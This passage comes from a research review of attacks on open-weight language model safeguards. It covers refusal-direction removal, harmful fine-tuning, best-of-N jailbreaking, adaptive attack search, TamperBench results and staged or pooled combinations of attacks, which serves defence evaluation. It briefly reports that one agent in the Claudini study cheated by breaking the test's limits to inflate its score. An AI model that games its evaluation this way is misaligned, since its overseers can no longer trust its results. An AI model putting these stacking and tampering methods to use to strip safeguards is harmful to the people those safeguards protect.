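| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7 | 11 | 97 |
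| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

The direction-removal figures come from the 96-version search described earlier, so they reflect what a patient attacker could achieve. Against SEAM, though, a much smaller search found most of the same successes. The prefilling figures probably understate how effective that attack can be, because Struppek and colleagues did much better with tailored openings.

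SEAM did little against direction removal, and the edit didn't trigger its self-destruction. After one such edit, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM also did badly against fine-tuning, the attack it was built for. In a separate comparison on the 8B model, fine-tuning succeeded on 73.4% of requests with SEAM and 76.6% without it. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on different data than Wang and colleagues used, which may explain some of this, but a safeguard that works only with the right training data is still weak.

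TAR is harder to judge. It looks much stronger than SEAM in the table, but it also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, and a model that is worse at answering questions in general will also give fewer harmful answers. The TAR results are also inconsistent. For the same full search, another table in the paper gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, not 62% and 33%. In the comparison that included fine-tuning, direction removal succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests, not 26%. The safest reading is that TAR offers some protection, but how much depends heavily on how one trains and tests it.

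### Training against direction removal

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. At each step, the training program removes the refusal direction from one layer of a copy of the model, choosing the layer where this most improves the prediction of harmful answers. It then changes the original weights so that the edited copy predicts those answers badly. In symbols, ART minimises

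$$-\gamma_{\text{ar}}\log\big(\text{CE}(\tilde\theta;\, y^-) + \varepsilon\big) + \gamma_{\text{ret}}\,\text{CE}(\theta;\, y^+)$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights, $\tilde\theta$ the edited copy, $y^-$ the harmful answers and $y^+$ safe examples that the model should still predict well. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite, and the two $\gamma$s set the balance.

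On the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ART lowered the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11% for the plain model and from 3% to 9% with SEAM, but lowered them from 13.5% to 5% with TAR.

ART alone gave the 8B Llama model no protection against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and that of direction removal to 67%. This was the best overall result in the comparison, but it is still far from safe. Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards will remain vulnerable to simple attacks if they suppress harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

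### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason for pessimism about defences that work by slowing harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, long steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take more, shorter steps. A defender can sharpen the curves by making some layers stretch their inputs more and adding a layer after each one to undo the extra stretching. The model's outputs stay the same, but training it becomes unstable. In experiments on language models of up to 20 billion parameters, this stopped ordinary fine-tuning almost completely.

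But an attacker who understands the defence can spread the stretching over more layers. If a network has $n$ layers and the largest stretching factor is $M$, adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers can reduce the largest factor to $M^{1/k}$. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, the factor falls to 10. If the defender raises $M$ a thousandfold, to 10 million, the attacker can still reduce the factor to 10 by raising $k$ from 4 to 7. The defender can make $M$ as large as they like, but the number of layers the attacker must add grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

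The proof depends on technical assumptions about the network, and the attack takes more skill than ordinary fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues recommend such defences against accidental misuse but not against determined attackers. Data filtering seems different, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as run the training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, is still the main test of filtering training data as a safeguard for language models. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and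 restored many of them. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of performance on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Rosati and colleagues also used. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, where models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

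The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either. The researchers also added false information about biothreats to the training text, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

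### What circuit breaking adds

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking makes it harder for a filtered model to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to keep its activations the same on harmless text. On dangerous text, it pushes the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to scramble the information later layers would use to answer.

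Circuit breaking and filtering fail against different attacks. When the researchers gave models a passage containing the answer to a biothreat question, filtered models answered well, but those that also had circuit breaking mostly didn't. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it more resistant to perturbed activations and to prompts that included worked examples. But circuit breaking alone failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on harmless text, whereas filtering held up. No combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

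### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps on the *Deep Ignorance* model costs only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but argued that the attacker would struggle to get the data. The WMDP training texts and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are deliberately fairly harmless. Dangerous material would be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker needs.

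Maiwald and colleagues trained protein-sequence models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on a database from which they had removed viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model. Biological sequence databases are mostly public, so the removed data are easy to get and filtering gives little protection for models of this kind.

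Rosati and colleagues' results seem to directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned its strongly filtered model, which passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at one setting but was still below 50% after 510 steps at a gentler one. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B took about 10 steps at the faster setting, so the filter still slowed the attack, but it held out for far fewer than the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the gap may come from the test, because they give scores on WMDP-Bio and not on its two harder versions, and a model may learn shortcuts for answering WMDP-Bio much faster than it learns biology. Until someone runs WMDP-Bio and the harder versions on the same attacked models, the 10,000-step figure is better treated as the result of one kind of attack than as a guarantee.

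*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge. It trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, the models kept more of their ability in related subjects than they did with document filtering. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the largest filtered model at predicting medical text, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Undoing the filter took up to 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training.

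In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by following every 50 ordinary pretraining steps on filtered text with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to bring its predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model. At 113 million parameters, an attacker needed only three times as much, so the method may work better on larger models.

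The absolute amounts are small, though. Document filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the stronger method failed after about 2 million, or 0.01% of the pretraining text. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, which depends largely on vocabulary and style. Even after a much longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model that was only filtered.

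It is unclear how these results carry over to the largest models. Two studies found that filtering removes more capability from larger models, but they disagree about how hard it is to undo. As models get larger, the fine-tuning needed shrinks as a share of pretraining in Rathi and Radford's results but grows in those of Maiwald and colleagues. The *Deep Ignorance* models, the largest language models in these tests, are about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the results.

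### Facts, tendencies and skills

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. If the steps of a procedure appear in a few thousand papers, removing those papers removes most of what a model could learn about the procedure. Filtering works less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these tendencies require no particular facts, so a model can acquire them from almost any text, and that some exposure to bad behaviour may help a model learn to avoid it.

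Rathi and Radford tested whether models ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, by training their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. Models trained with medical words removed learned this better than unfiltered models. Models trained with whole documents removed did worse, and refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. Apparently, a model can learn to refuse a whole subject just by recognising it as unfamiliar. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse only the most dangerous questions.

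Even to keep facts out of a model, a developer has to know which documents to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but points out that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless found that Evo 2's activations predicted the virulence of influenza strains much better than a general-purpose Llama model's did. The study didn't compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show how much the filter helped, but some of the relevant knowledge evidently came from other data.

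Selective gradient masking is designed to handle documents that a data filter misses. It trains the model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in designated weights, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), this method removed biology knowledge learned from Wikipedia and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did, but it required more computing power. A developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users and release only the reduced one.

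Dual-use skills such as hacking are probably the hardest case. None of these studies tried to filter out hacking ability, so this judgment rests on how such skills arise. A developer can remove descriptions of known attacks, but finding a flaw in a program and writing simple malicious code both draw mostly on ordinary programming knowledge. The medical experiments suggest that a wider filter would also weaken related skills. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering and suppression hurt performance on biology questions several times more than on general ones, because biology overlaps with medicine. Hacking overlaps with programming at least as much, and programming is one of the main things people want these models for.

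## Searching for an attack that works

TAR held up against fine-tuning in its developers' tests but mostly failed quickly in tests by Rosati and colleagues. The tests differed in several ways, but changing only an attack's settings can easily be enough to defeat a safeguard that held before. Someone attacking a downloaded model can look for a version that works through adaptive search, using the results of earlier attempts and anything they know about the safeguard to choose what to try next.

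### Repeating, varying and tuning an attack

The simplest way to use an attack budget is to repeat one attack. A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. When Struppek and colleagues kept repeating requests to DeepSeek-R1, it eventually answered most of them.

An attacker can also try variants of an attack instead of repeating the same one. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) made small random changes to the text of requests and sent them to the leading hosted models of the time. After 500 tries, varied requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as identical ones, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests asked once in plain form, and to 78% when the researchers could try up to 10,000 variations of each. When they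 resent a successful variation, it worked only about 20% of the time, so the search had mostly found inputs that work occasionally. Someone running a downloaded model can avoid this by setting it to always pick the most likely token, so a variant that works once keeps working on that request.

Random variation still works on later models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared it with a more sophisticated attack on GPT-4.1-mini. The sophisticated attack did better on the first try, but random variation had overtaken it by the 15th. A ranking of attacks or safeguards based on single tries can therefore be wrong for an attacker who tries many times.

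An attacker can go further by tuning an attack to a particular safeguard, using feedback or knowledge of its design to steer the search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. MELON runs the system twice and compares its behaviour. An automated search using feedback alone succeeded 76% of the time, and adding knowledge of MELON's design raised the success rate to 95%. Developers usually publish how their tamper-resistant safeguards work, so an attacker can expect to have both feedback and knowledge of the design.

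### Why holding against one attack proves little

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including MELON. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attacks required no fundamentally new ideas. They all repeated a loop in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how the system responds, and uses the best inputs to propose more.

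The original figures were low largely because developers had tested against fixed lists of known attack prompts, or had run general-purpose attacks with small budgets and without adapting them to the defence. Some had also trained their models on attacks similar to those in the tests. Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of attacks on a standard fixed test, but 96% when the researchers searched for attacks. The search method also matters. Against a model defended with circuit breaking, Hughes and colleagues' 10,000 random variations had succeeded on 52% of requests, while an attack that learned from its results succeeded on all of them.

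These attacks changed only the input, but the same reasoning applies to tampering. A fine-tuning attack with one dataset and one step size is as fixed as a list of prompts. It can show that a safeguard is broken, but its failure rules out very few other attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that an experiment can at most show that researchers tried as hard as they could to break a defence and failed.

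Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and they say that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours. That is the right standard for a claim that a safeguard can't be beaten. But a safeguard that takes days of computing to beat may still stop most people, even if it doesn't stop a well-equipped attacker. When deciding whether a safeguard is worth having, it is therefore useful to know how attackers' success grows with the computing power they use.

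### How success grows with the number of tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $N = 20$, this is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. In Kuo and colleagues' results, one randomly chosen version of their weight edit broke 4% of BeaverTails requests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM. Twenty random versions broke 39%, well below the calculated 56%.

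The formula overshoots because requests differ. If 8% of variants work on each request in one half of the set and none work on the other half, the average is still 4%, but 20 tries break $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.92^{20})$, or about 41%, of the requests, and no number of tries will break more than 50%. Extra tries on a weak request are mostly wasted once it has broken, while the most resistant requests need far more tries than the average suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real jailbreaking data, including the data from Hughes and colleagues. The formula fitted each request separately, but the average rose much more slowly because attacks on a small number of requests had very low chances of success.

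Feng and colleagues turned this into a way of forecasting. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the success rate is then approximately

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is smaller when more of the requests are nearly unbreakable. If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the budget halves the share of requests still unbroken. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, halving that share takes about 5.7 times as many tries. From 100 tries per request, their best method predicted success after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. So a developer can estimate what a patient attacker would achieve without running the whole attack.

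The table gives more of Kuo and colleagues' figures for the 8B model, in percent. The "predicted" figures come from applying the simple formula to the success rate of one random variant. The researchers picked the "chosen" variants by ranking them on how well they did on a separate set of requests.

| Benchmark | Safeguard | 1 random | 20 random, predicted | 20 random, measured | 1 chosen | 5 chosen | All 96 |
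|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 56 | 39 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 64 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 56 | 49 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 94 | 52 | 30 | 47 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 64 | 56 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 30 | over 99 | 66 | 40 | 56 | 77 |

Against SEAM, choosing a variant in advance generally worked better than trying many at random. One chosen variant worked on 58% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 4% for one random variant and 39% for twenty. On HarmBench, however, the single chosen variant worked on only 8% of requests. Five chosen variants worked on 90%, so at least one of the other four must have been much better than the one ranked first. Kuo and colleagues don't explain this. The top-ranked variant may have been lucky on the requests they used for ranking, in which case an attacker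 can reduce the risk by keeping several candidates.

Against TAR, however, the chosen variant did barely better than a random one on BeaverTails (6% versus 5%). The successes were scattered over many variants, so an attacker who wants to keep a single edited model would gain little from this attack.

Kuo and colleagues also argue that the attack budget doesn't need to grow with the size of the model. Twenty random variants achieved on average 64% of the full search's success rate on the 1-billion-parameter models and 66% on the 8-billion-parameter models. But their figures for the 3-billion-parameter models work out at only about 43%, which makes the pattern look less general.

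### When the best result is any use

The 73% in the last column for SEAM on BeaverTails combines the successes of 96 edited models, each of which could have a much lower success rate. Someone who edits a model once and shares the file is sharing something closer to the 58% model. On HarmBench, if they rely on the ranking alone, it is closer to the 8% model.

To get the benefit of the full search, an attacker has to put each request to many edited models and pick out the good answer. In Kuo and colleagues' experiment, a judge model picked the answer. An attacker can easily discard refusals, but how hard it is to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one depends on the task. An attacker can read scam messages to find a convincing one, or run programs to see which work. A novice with twenty descriptions of a chemical procedure may have no way to tell which one is right, and testing them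 could be slow, expensive and dangerous.

Researchers have run into the same difficulty with ordinary problem-solving. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports from earlier work that as a model samples more answers, the share of maths and coding problems with at least one correct answer keeps growing. It adds that the share solved by common selection methods, such as majority voting, levels off well below that.

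Mistakes by the judge also add up over many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time. After 96 tries, it will have flagged at least one answer for about 86% of requests ($1 - 0.98^{96}$), even if the attack never works. Kuo and colleagues' judge was evidently better than this, at least on some models, since the 48 variants they tried on the 1-billion-parameter TAR model together broke only 10% of BeaverTails requests.

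Researchers disagree about how much a judge's false alarms inflate published results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a single flagged answer is weak evidence that an attack worked. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved best-of-N sampling from the most successful attack to the least successful. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 flagged answers. Repeated sampling was often less affected by false alarms than single tries were, because most successful runs contained several flagged answers. The two findings are compatible because a search that stops at the first flagged answer relies on one judgment, whereas several flagged answers make it more likely that at least one is genuine. Hughes and colleagues avoided most of the problem by having people check every flagged answer.

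### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far of attackers who search for an attack that works. It tests nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the models had only been pretrained, others had also had instruction or safety training, and five were versions of one Llama model with published defences added.

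Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, some of them in French or with jailbreak-style wording added. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, to imitate someone who weakens a model by accident. The last one perturbed the model's internal representation of the input while it ran. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers ran 40 trials, using software that chose new settings based on the results of earlier trials. They ran the perturbation attack at only one setting because it needed seven to eight times as much computation, so it may be stronger than its relatively mild results on the larger models suggest.

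A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The reported figures are averages of these scores, so they aren't directly comparable with attack success rates. From each set of trials, Hossain and colleagues took the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

This limit matters because a search based only on harmfulness can select a broken model. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful after one fine-tuning attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. The judge scored its answers as highly harmful, but a model that weak probably couldn't help anyone do much. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, so the results depend partly on how much lost ability an attacker would accept.

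Even with the 10% limit, every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. On 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was fine-tuning the model to respond to a jailbreak, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective. Size didn't protect the larger models, as Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 in smaller searches.

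Low scores didn't always mean strong safeguards. The smallest Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter one, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. In the Llama family, instruction-trained models were slightly more harmful than those without that training, apparently because they were better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

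The defences did badly. Of the five ready-made defended models, the TAR version did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. It still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A second judge model rated it much safer after these attacks, with an average score of 0.41 against 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, against 45% for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format caused part of this gap, but it remained large after the researchers allowed for them.

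Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings in the original papers. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both safety-trained models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and still didn't prevent high harmfulness scores. The 10% limit on lost ability doesn't reflect this drop because it is measured from the defended model's score, which was already that low. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

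Defenders can also search for settings that make their defences work better. Several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers tuned two of them, Booster and a variant of TAR, against a weakened attack that used less training and mostly harmless data. They then searched again for the best attack on the tuned models. Under the weakened attack, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Tuning the TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. But under the full-strength attack, every version had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. A well-tuned defence may therefore protect against careless or half-hearted fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights can use the stronger attack.

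The 21 models tested were a narrower sample than the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* suggests when it describes them as among the most popular. The largest had 8 billion parameters, and five were research versions with added defences. The study also left out safeguards based on data filtering. The researchers ran each of the nine attacks separately and did not include refusal-direction removal, so a real attacker has more options than the study covered.

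### AI agents that run the search

In 2025, people were still better than automated methods at finding attacks that work. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Since then, researchers have handed more of the work to AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and decide what to do next.

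In *Claudini* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and other models received 33 published attack methods, a scoring program and a fixed amount of compute per test. They repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new methods, mostly without human help. All the methods used white-box access to find text that, when added to an input, pushes a model towards a chosen output. Against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best published method succeeded on 47.5% of new requests about weapons capable of mass harm. The agents' best methods from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

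The agents also developed methods on three small models, and these methods later succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The best published methods reached 82% after 100 rounds of conventional automated tuning each. TamperBench's 40-trial searches used the same kind of tuning, so agents might well find stronger fine-tuning attacks than those searches did, although *Claudini* didn't test tampering.

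Most of the improvement came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse when they started with only one published method, even with internet access. They also cheated, and one agent that had run out of real improvements began breaking the test's limits and searching for starting points that happened to score well. This raised its score in development but didn't help on new requests. An attacker who relies on an agent therefore needs a sound way to check its results, as does one who relies on repeated tries.

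*AutoRISE* (2026) applies a similar loop to jailbreaks written in ordinary language. A coding agent rewrites the program that produces the jailbreaks, tests it on several models and keeps or reverses each change according to the score. The agent can change the whole strategy as well as its settings. It also receives the judges' reasons, which are more informative than the score alone.

*Claudini* argues that a defence should at least survive this kind of search before anyone believes claims about its robustness. It also argues that the potential for serious misuse is limited, partly because its methods need white-box access to the target. That requirement helps protect hosted models with secret weights, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. An attacker also may not need a hosted agent, whose provider might notice and intervene, because Moonshot AI's open-weight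 Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at developing these methods.

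## How attacks are combined

The agents in *Claudini* merged parts of published attacks into new ones. An attacker can also use several existing attacks on one model without changing them. This kind of combined attack can take four forms.

In a chain, the attacker applies one change on top of another and uses only the final result. Kuo and colleagues tested a chain by removing a model's refusal direction and then prefilling the edited model's answers. A staged attack is a chain in which each step defeats a different safeguard, so no step is enough by itself. In a pool, the attacker tries each attack separately and needs only one to succeed. Routing gives the harmless work to an intact model and the harmful work to an altered one, which may be a copy of the same model.

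A pool is much easier to predict than a chain. Let $S_A(r)$ be 1 if attack $A$ gets a harmful answer to request $r$, and 0 otherwise. A pool of attacks $A$ and $B$ succeeds on $r$ when

$$\max\big(S_A(r),\, S_B(r)\big) = 1$$

so it always does at least as well as the better of the two. A chain succeeds when $S_{B \circ A}(r) = 1$, where $B \circ A$ means applying $B$ to whatever $A$ produced. The separate results for $A$ and $B$ don't settle this. The chain may work where both attacks failed, or fail where one of them worked, so someone has to test it.

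How much a pool gains depends on how far its members overlap. If $A$ breaks requests 1 to 6 out of ten and $B$ breaks requests 5 to 8, the pool breaks eight. If $B$ breaks only requests 1 to 4, it adds nothing. Struppek and colleagues therefore reported the success rate of their best single prefilling strategy as well as the rate for all 23 together:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a}\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{v}\, \mathbf{1}\left[h(r,a,v) \ge 0.8\right]$$

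This formula chooses one strategy for the whole set of requests, whereas $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ lets the attacker use a different one for each request. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ was more than double the single-strategy rate, so different openings must have broken different requests. Kuo and colleagues' 96-version search was also a pool, because it applied each edit to a separate copy of the model.

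### What access each form needs

| Form | What an attacker can do without the weights | What requires the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Combine changes to the text, or add a jailbreak to a model fine-tuned through an API | Any step that edits weights directly or alters activations |
| Staged attack | Attack a provider's safeguards one after another, with the risk that the provider notices | Working through the safeguards in private, with direct edits where useful |
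| Pool | Try many prompts, within the provider's limits | Trying many edited copies |
| Routing | Send harmless work to a hosted model | Running a directly edited model for the harmful work |

So attackers can use all four forms without having the weights, but some of the attacks they might combine do require the weights. *MT-JailBench* (2026) combined attacks without using weights. It split published multi-turn jailbreaks into components and built a new attack from the strongest parts of two of those jailbreaks. The new attack had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models, including all the open-weight models and most of the hosted ones.

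Attackers could combine more attacks on hosted models before Anthropic restricted prefilling and OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, since July 2026 even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs unless they have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. Anyone with a downloaded model can still prefill its answers and fine-tune it.

### Why attacks on different parts fit together

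A model's next token depends on its weights and on all the text in front of it. That text can include documents, the user's request and the opening of the answer. If $\theta$ is the weights, $d$ the documents, $x$ the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ an opening of $k$ tokens that the attacker wrote, the model picks the next token from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid d,\, x,\, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

An attacker can combine a weight edit, a prefill, a jailbreak and a set of documents without redesigning any of them, because the attacker can change each one without changing the others. An edited model still takes in text and produces text, so a prefill written for the original model also runs on it. Kuo and colleagues, for example, used the same prefill on every model, edited or not.

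Attacks on the same part are harder to combine. Two prefills can't both supply the first words of an answer, and a second round of fine-tuning may overwrite some of the first. Two jailbreaks can contradict each other, which may be why *MT-JailBench* took attacks apart before recombining them.

Even attacks on different parts of a model can interfere with each other, because they all affect the same computation. For example, fine-tuning changes the model's activations, so a refusal direction measured beforehand may match them less well afterwards. If two attacks exploit the same weakness, the second may also add little. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of attacks that changed only the input, which is consistent with both kinds partly exploiting the same weakness.

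### Fine-tuning plus supplied text

*Deep Ignorance* contains the clearest example of a staged attack. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering, which kept dangerous knowledge out of the models, with circuit breaking, which made it harder for the models to use that knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. Together, the two safeguards seemed to cover both possible sources of an answer, the model's own knowledge and the prompt.

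To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The resulting 1,000-question test has two modes. In closed-book mode the model gets only the question, and in open-book mode it also gets a passage containing the answer. A model that does badly in closed-book mode but well in open-book mode lacks the knowledge but can use it when it is provided.

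The filtered models fitted this description. With circuit breaking added, they mostly failed the open-book test too. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before giving them the open-book test, none of the defences worked, including filtering combined with circuit breaking and a version that added training against perturbed activations.

The two steps probably worked because each dealt with a different safeguard. Fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the passage supplied the facts that filtering had removed, so the attacker didn't have to train the model on the missing biology. Fine-tuning on harmless text is enough to undo circuit breaking, so the first step may not need dangerous data, but the researchers don't report testing the combined attack that way.

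This is a problem for layered defences in general, which are strongest when an attacker has to beat every layer in one attempt. Someone with the weights can remove one safeguard, check that it is gone, save the result and start on the next. Staged attacks on the safeguards around hosted models also exist, but the provider may notice an early step and stop the later ones.

The result is strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but only weak evidence that the attack would help someone do harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. The design of their test supports this. If a non-expert can easily answer a question after reading the abstract, someone who has the abstract doesn't need a model.

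A model could add more by finding the right papers among thousands, combining them or explaining them to a novice. The test measured none of this, because the passage always contained the answer. The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so larger ones would probably be much better at working with documents.

A hosted model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge out of a model and then give trusted users access to a database containing that knowledge. But a developer who publishes the weights can't control which documents people supply to the model.

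### Jailbreak-tuning

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combined harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak in a single training run. The attacker adds the jailbreak to each training request, so the model learns to respond to that jailbreak in particular. The attacker then uses the same jailbreak when making real requests.

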